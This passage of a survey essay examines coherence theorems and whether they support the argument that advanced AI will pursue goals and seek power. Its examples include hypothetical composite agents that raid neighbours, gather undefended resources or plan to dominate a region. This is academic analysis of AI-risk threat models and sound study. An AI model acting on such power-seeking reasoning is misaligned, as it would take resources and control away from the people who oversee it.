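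Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of "vulnerabilities", weaknesses that make it waste resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the idea. His usual example of a vulnerable agent pays a cent to have a switch thrown and another cent to have it thrown back. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), he describes a very large family of theorems that point towards expected utility. He accepts that a machine might still go in circles in ways too subtle for people to notice, but thinks people could then reasonably treat it as coherent.

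### What the theorems prove

The best-known coherence theorem is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. For each axiom, there is a composite agent that violates it.

| Axiom | What it requires | A composite agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Members with vetoes |
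| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Three members who decide by majority vote |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves the preference between them unchanged | Members whose expected utilities the agent averages geometrically |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | One member always comes first, and the other only breaks ties |

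The theorem doesn't show that any of these agents loses anything by breaking an axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley finds the same gap in Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, neither of which mentions dominated strategies. Both derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they are about beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. It would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth 1 pound if it rains, and 60 pence for a ticket worth 1 pound if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost 1.20 pounds and are certain to return only 1 pound. Correcting the agent's probabilities would prevent the loss, but wouldn't determine how many gardens a library is worth to it. Cox's theorem is also about degrees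 of belief.

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose an agent must choose a plan before it knows the weather, and each plan has a score for each kind of weather. According to the theorem, a plan is undominated if and only if it maximizes the expected score for some set of probabilities that gives every kind of weather a nonzero probability. But this assumes that each plan has a single score in each case, so the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. If one plan builds six gardens and four libraries in any weather, and another builds five of each, the probabilities of the weather don't determine which plan is better.

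Weighting the members' utilities could decide between plans. If the agent can also use lotteries, any undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of those utilities. But weights that fit one choice may not fit the next. In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob choose Boston over Atlanta when California is not an option. This maximizes a weighted sum only if Bob's weight is at least a quarter. When Bob may get the California job, they choose Atlanta as their fallback, which requires his weight to be at most a quarter. An observer could find weights to match each decision after the fact without being able to predict the next one.

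Thornley also finds that Omohundro's proof leaves out continuity and completeness. Because it overlooks completeness, the proof treats any agent that has no circular preferences as if it ranked all its options, which an agent with vetoes doesn't do.

Even an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms may fail to respect dominance. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* proves this for the very wide range of events that Savage allowed. Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With a countable list of states, Savage's axioms give each state a probability of zero, although the states together have a probability of one. Now suppose one plan is better than another by 1/n in state n. The first thousand states together have a probability of zero, so the expected advantage is less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any finite number of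 states, so the expected advantage is zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two plans, even though one is better in every state.

The usual repair is to assign probabilities only to certain events, and to require that the probability of at least one event in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Expected utility then respects dominance. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about relying on Savage's theorem, but it doesn't give us reason to expect machines to choose badly.

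### How much depends on the definition

Money-pump arguments are meant to supply what the theorems lack, but Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If Thornley is right that an agent can safely keep its preferential gaps, that assumption is unjustified.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. All theorems have conditions, and Shah offered a simple theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and never loses money on a series of switches that ends where it began. If the agent would pay to switch from world A to world B, and from B to C, then it would not pay to switch from C back to A. Shah acknowledged that this theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch.

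Thornley replied that the coherence argument needs a theorem whose only condition is that the agent avoids dominated strategies. Shah agreed that no such theorem exists, but thought it unreasonable to demand one, since plain English summaries routinely leave out some of a theorem's conditions. For most purposes this is a dispute about wording, but it matters more for composite agents. A group whose members hold vetoes lacks complete preferences, so a theorem that assumes completeness can't show that the vetoes will disappear.

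In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, another critic challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. The European Union is a plausible candidate, since any member can veto changes to taxation. Although it isn't an AI, it shows that a system with incomplete preferences can be very powerful.

One reviewer of Thornley's article argued that people need a mathematical account of pursuing goals, because they want AIs that achieve goals and worry about AIs with bad ones. The reviewer considered the coherence theorems only moderate evidence that expected utility belongs in that account, and saw better evidence in how much has been built on it, including control theory, learning theory and game theory. On this view, a critic should show where that body of work fails and what would do better.

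This is a good reason to keep using expected utility, but it doesn't settle how many utility functions an agent has. Nash's bargaining theory, which is part of the same body of work, gives each bargainer its own utility function without assuming that the pair has one. A researcher could accept everything the reviewer said and still model an advanced AI as several maximizers that bargain with each other.

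### Whether advanced agents would avoid exploitation

The second premise of the coherence argument is also open to doubt. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines a version of the argument in which advanced AI avoids exploitation, meaning a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model how an AI behaves. He sees the clearest gap in the argument at the continuity axiom, because violating it doesn't lead to a guaranteed loss.

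Suppose one member of an agent cares about gardens, and its preferences always come first. The agent has five gardens and five libraries, and faces a one-in-a-million risk of losing a garden. It would give up a library to remove that risk, and would do the same if the risk were one in a billion. It gives up a lot for very little, but it does get something for each library. Bales doubts that every advanced AI would avoid such choices. An AI that cared about wellbeing might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and so give up the same fixed amount to avoid any chance of it, however small.

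He also points out that successful institutions are often exploitable. Company boards operate under fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle. A democracy's preferences can also cycle as one government replaces another. Either the danger of exploitation is small in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh it. This matters for AI risk because a company with such a board can still buy up its rivals.

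To exploit an agent in this way, someone has to know about the flaw, want to use it and control the options on offer. A person who wants to take advantage of an agent usually has easier methods, such as lying to it or threatening it, and these work on perfectly consistent agents too. Consistency also has costs:

- The effort could go into other abilities, such as a better understanding of financial markets.
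- Exact expected utility maximization is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes finely between situations.
- An AI that builds a more consistent successor may not like what the successor does. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor settles on preferring A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which its maker regards as paying for something worse.

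Bales concludes that advanced AIs probably won't be completely immune to exploitation. He finds it more plausible that development will push them closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. A composite agent could then behave like a single maximizer in everyday situations while its members still have unresolved disagreements about unusual choices. Seizing power would be an unusual choice for most agents, so their everyday consistency may be weak evidence of whether they would attempt it.

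### From maximizing utility to pursuing goals

Even if the first three steps of the argument succeeded, the fourth would not follow. Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because an observer can always give the highest score to whatever the agent did. Bales illustrates this with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Although the agent seems to be going in circles, it might value a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time.

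The same method works for members with vetoes. No utility function over pizzas can represent John and David's choices, but one over whole histories can, because it can give mushroom a different value depending on which pizza they had before. They would then count as expected utility maximizers without changing their behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also thought Shah's argument was sound, but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

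Grace (2021) proposes such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She replies to Shah that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An agent whose internal preferences conflict has a reason to change them, even if an observer could describe all its behaviour as coherent.

She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, then saves 1 dollar by switching to evening-only access. It now pays 6 dollars for less than it had at 5. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes accepting offers. But if it wants good memberships and low prices, it has a reason to fix the way it weighs them, and so do its makers. Competition could have the same effect by favouring assistants that waste less.

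Grace's other example is a composite agent. Two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Likewise, an agent kept at its default by vetoes may be restrained only while its members disagree. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts are one way for them to reach agreement.

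She expects agents that become more coherent to stay much the same, but to be less conflicted and therefore more forceful. Two people who keep taking turns driving and want to go to different towns will get less far in any direction than either would alone. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort starting and cancelling projects.

The strength of this force is unclear. Grace acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, although machines may be easier to change. She adds that coherence arguments may not apply to an AI that has nothing like preferences. The force could also have several results. The couple might agree on the mountain, take turns, or go home separately, and only some of these outcomes leave the car with a single destination.

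### An argument from dominance alone

The case for power-seeking can avoid most of these problems by skipping the single utility function:

1. Each member prefers more of what it wants to less.
2. With a certain resource, the agent could do better for at least one member and no worse for any.
3. The agent does not pursue dominated plans.
4. The agent therefore takes the resource.

Suppose someone leaves 10 units by the roadside, free for anyone to take. An agent with five gardens and five libraries could use them to have ten of each, so leaving them there is dominated. This holds even if the members have no common scale for comparing gardens and libraries and no agreed weights. The argument can apply to agents that break any of the axioms in the table, provided they don't pass up improvements that every member would accept.

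Bales's doubts about the second premise of the coherence argument have less force here. He doubts that agents will protect themselves against every possible exploiter, but an agent that ignores free resources loses them without anyone exploiting it. He accepts that agents are likely to acquire some limited protection against losses that arise in the normal course of events. The larger the resource, the more an agent or its makers would gain by fixing whatever led the agent to ignore it.

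However, the argument covers only resources that are free, safe and shareable. It still works if the agent has to use some of a resource to get more of it, since using 2 units to get 10 leaves more for everyone. But suppose collecting the units would delay the gardens by a month, and the gardens member cares about both how many gardens there are and how soon they are finished. Then neither option is better in every respect. The member can choose only if it has some view about how many extra gardens would make up for a month's delay, and dominance doesn't provide one.

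Risk raises the same difficulty. Suppose the agent has 10 units and could raid its neighbour. If the raid succeeds, the agent will have 20 units, and if it fails, the agent will be left with 1. Its two members always split what it has. As long as failure is possible, refusing isn't dominated, because in that case the members would have been better off staying at home. Attempting the raid isn't dominated either. The lowest acceptable chance of success depends on how the members or the agent weigh a gain against a loss:

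| How the agent or its members judge the raid | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Expected number of buildings | above 47% |
| Expected square root of the number of buildings | above 62% |
| Geometric average of the stock over chance outcomes | above 77% |
| Worst possible outcome | 100% |
| Dominance alone | a clear answer only at 0% or 100% |

A defender could apply dominance to the members' expected utilities instead of to outcomes, but this assumes that each member is an expected utility maximizer. The defender would then need the coherence argument again to explain why the members are consistent. For example, if both members care about the expected number of buildings, each gains from the raid at any chance of success above 47 per cent, so refusing would be dominated in this sense.

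Comparing overall probabilities helps in some cases. Suppose an agent has a 3 per cent chance of losing everything to a raid if it keeps its 10 units, but only a 2 per cent chance if it gathers another 10. Gathering gives it a better chance of having at least any given amount, so it is the better option whatever the members' attitude to risk. If gathering increased the chance of losing everything to 4 per cent, the comparison would no longer favour either option, and the agent would again have to weigh gains against losses.

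Shareability also limits the argument. For example, refusing the plant nursery was not dominated, because accepting it would have left the libraries member worse off. A weighted sum would settle the matter, but choosing the weights involves another trade-off, which members can reasonably dispute.

Few resources meet all three conditions. Idle computing time and sunlight falling on unused land might come close. Most valuable resources belong to someone who may fight back, so taking them is risky. Dominance alone therefore supports the prediction that agents will take resources nobody defends, which is much weaker than the prediction that they will try to take over.

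The more capable the agents are, the weaker the missing assumption can be. Only the first rule in the table favours a raid with an even chance of success, but every rule that allows any trade-off favours one with a 99.9999 per cent chance. An argument about extremely powerful agents therefore only needs to assume that they will accept tiny risks for large gains. Nearly any agent that gets much done has to accept some risks of that size.

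### What a case without coherence theorems still needs

Shah, Grace and Bales agree that the case for AI risk needs a reason to expect AIs that pursue goals. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons that don't involve coherence. One is that people want goals achieved, so developers will build systems that can achieve them. Grace reconstructs the rest of the case without a theorem: AIs that pursue goals very competently are likely to be better than people at getting what they want, so any mismatch between their goals and people's is a serious risk.

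That reasoning doesn't require an AI to have one goal. Two members that bargain well can competently pursue both gardens and libraries, and their neighbour would have to worry about both. Having several members weakens the inference that an advanced agent will act on one fixed utility function. But it weakens the argument from competence only when the decision rule makes the agent less competent or gives a member reason to block the harm. One commenter made a similar point about Petersen's rule for incomplete preferences. If the rule works as intended, a powerful agent that follows it will probably get what it wants, which may not be what people want.

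Composite agents complicate claims about how much power an AI would seek. Bales suggests that the danger lies in broad goals, which have no limit on when, where or how much, such as winning as many chess games as possible. Coherence alone doesn't make an agent's goals broad, since an expected utility maximizer might want 20 gardens and nothing more. In a composite agent, one member with a broad goal can be enough to keep the agent gathering resources, though the other members' vetoes can stop it once expansion makes them worse off.

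Persistence depends on whether the members agree on the project and who controls the agent over time. Suppose a plan to dominate a region takes ten years, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that control will pass to a member that cancels it. The plan survives with a probability of

0.8^10 ≈ 11 per cent.

If every member likes the plan, changes of control don't matter, and the agent can be as persistent as one with a single goal. Perfect coherence wouldn't guarantee persistence either, because a coherent agent might care only about today.

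Expected utility theory also doesn't settle how much risk an agent should accept. Of two agents that maximize expected utility, one could require a 47 per cent chance of success before favouring a raid and the other 77 per cent, if the first valued every unit equally and the second valued the logarithm of its stock. If they became members of one agent that needed unanimity to change its default, their choice at chances between those thresholds would depend on the default. The cautious member could block any raid with a chance below 77 per cent if the default was to stay at home. If the default was to raid, the bold member could keep the raid going at any chance above 47 per cent.
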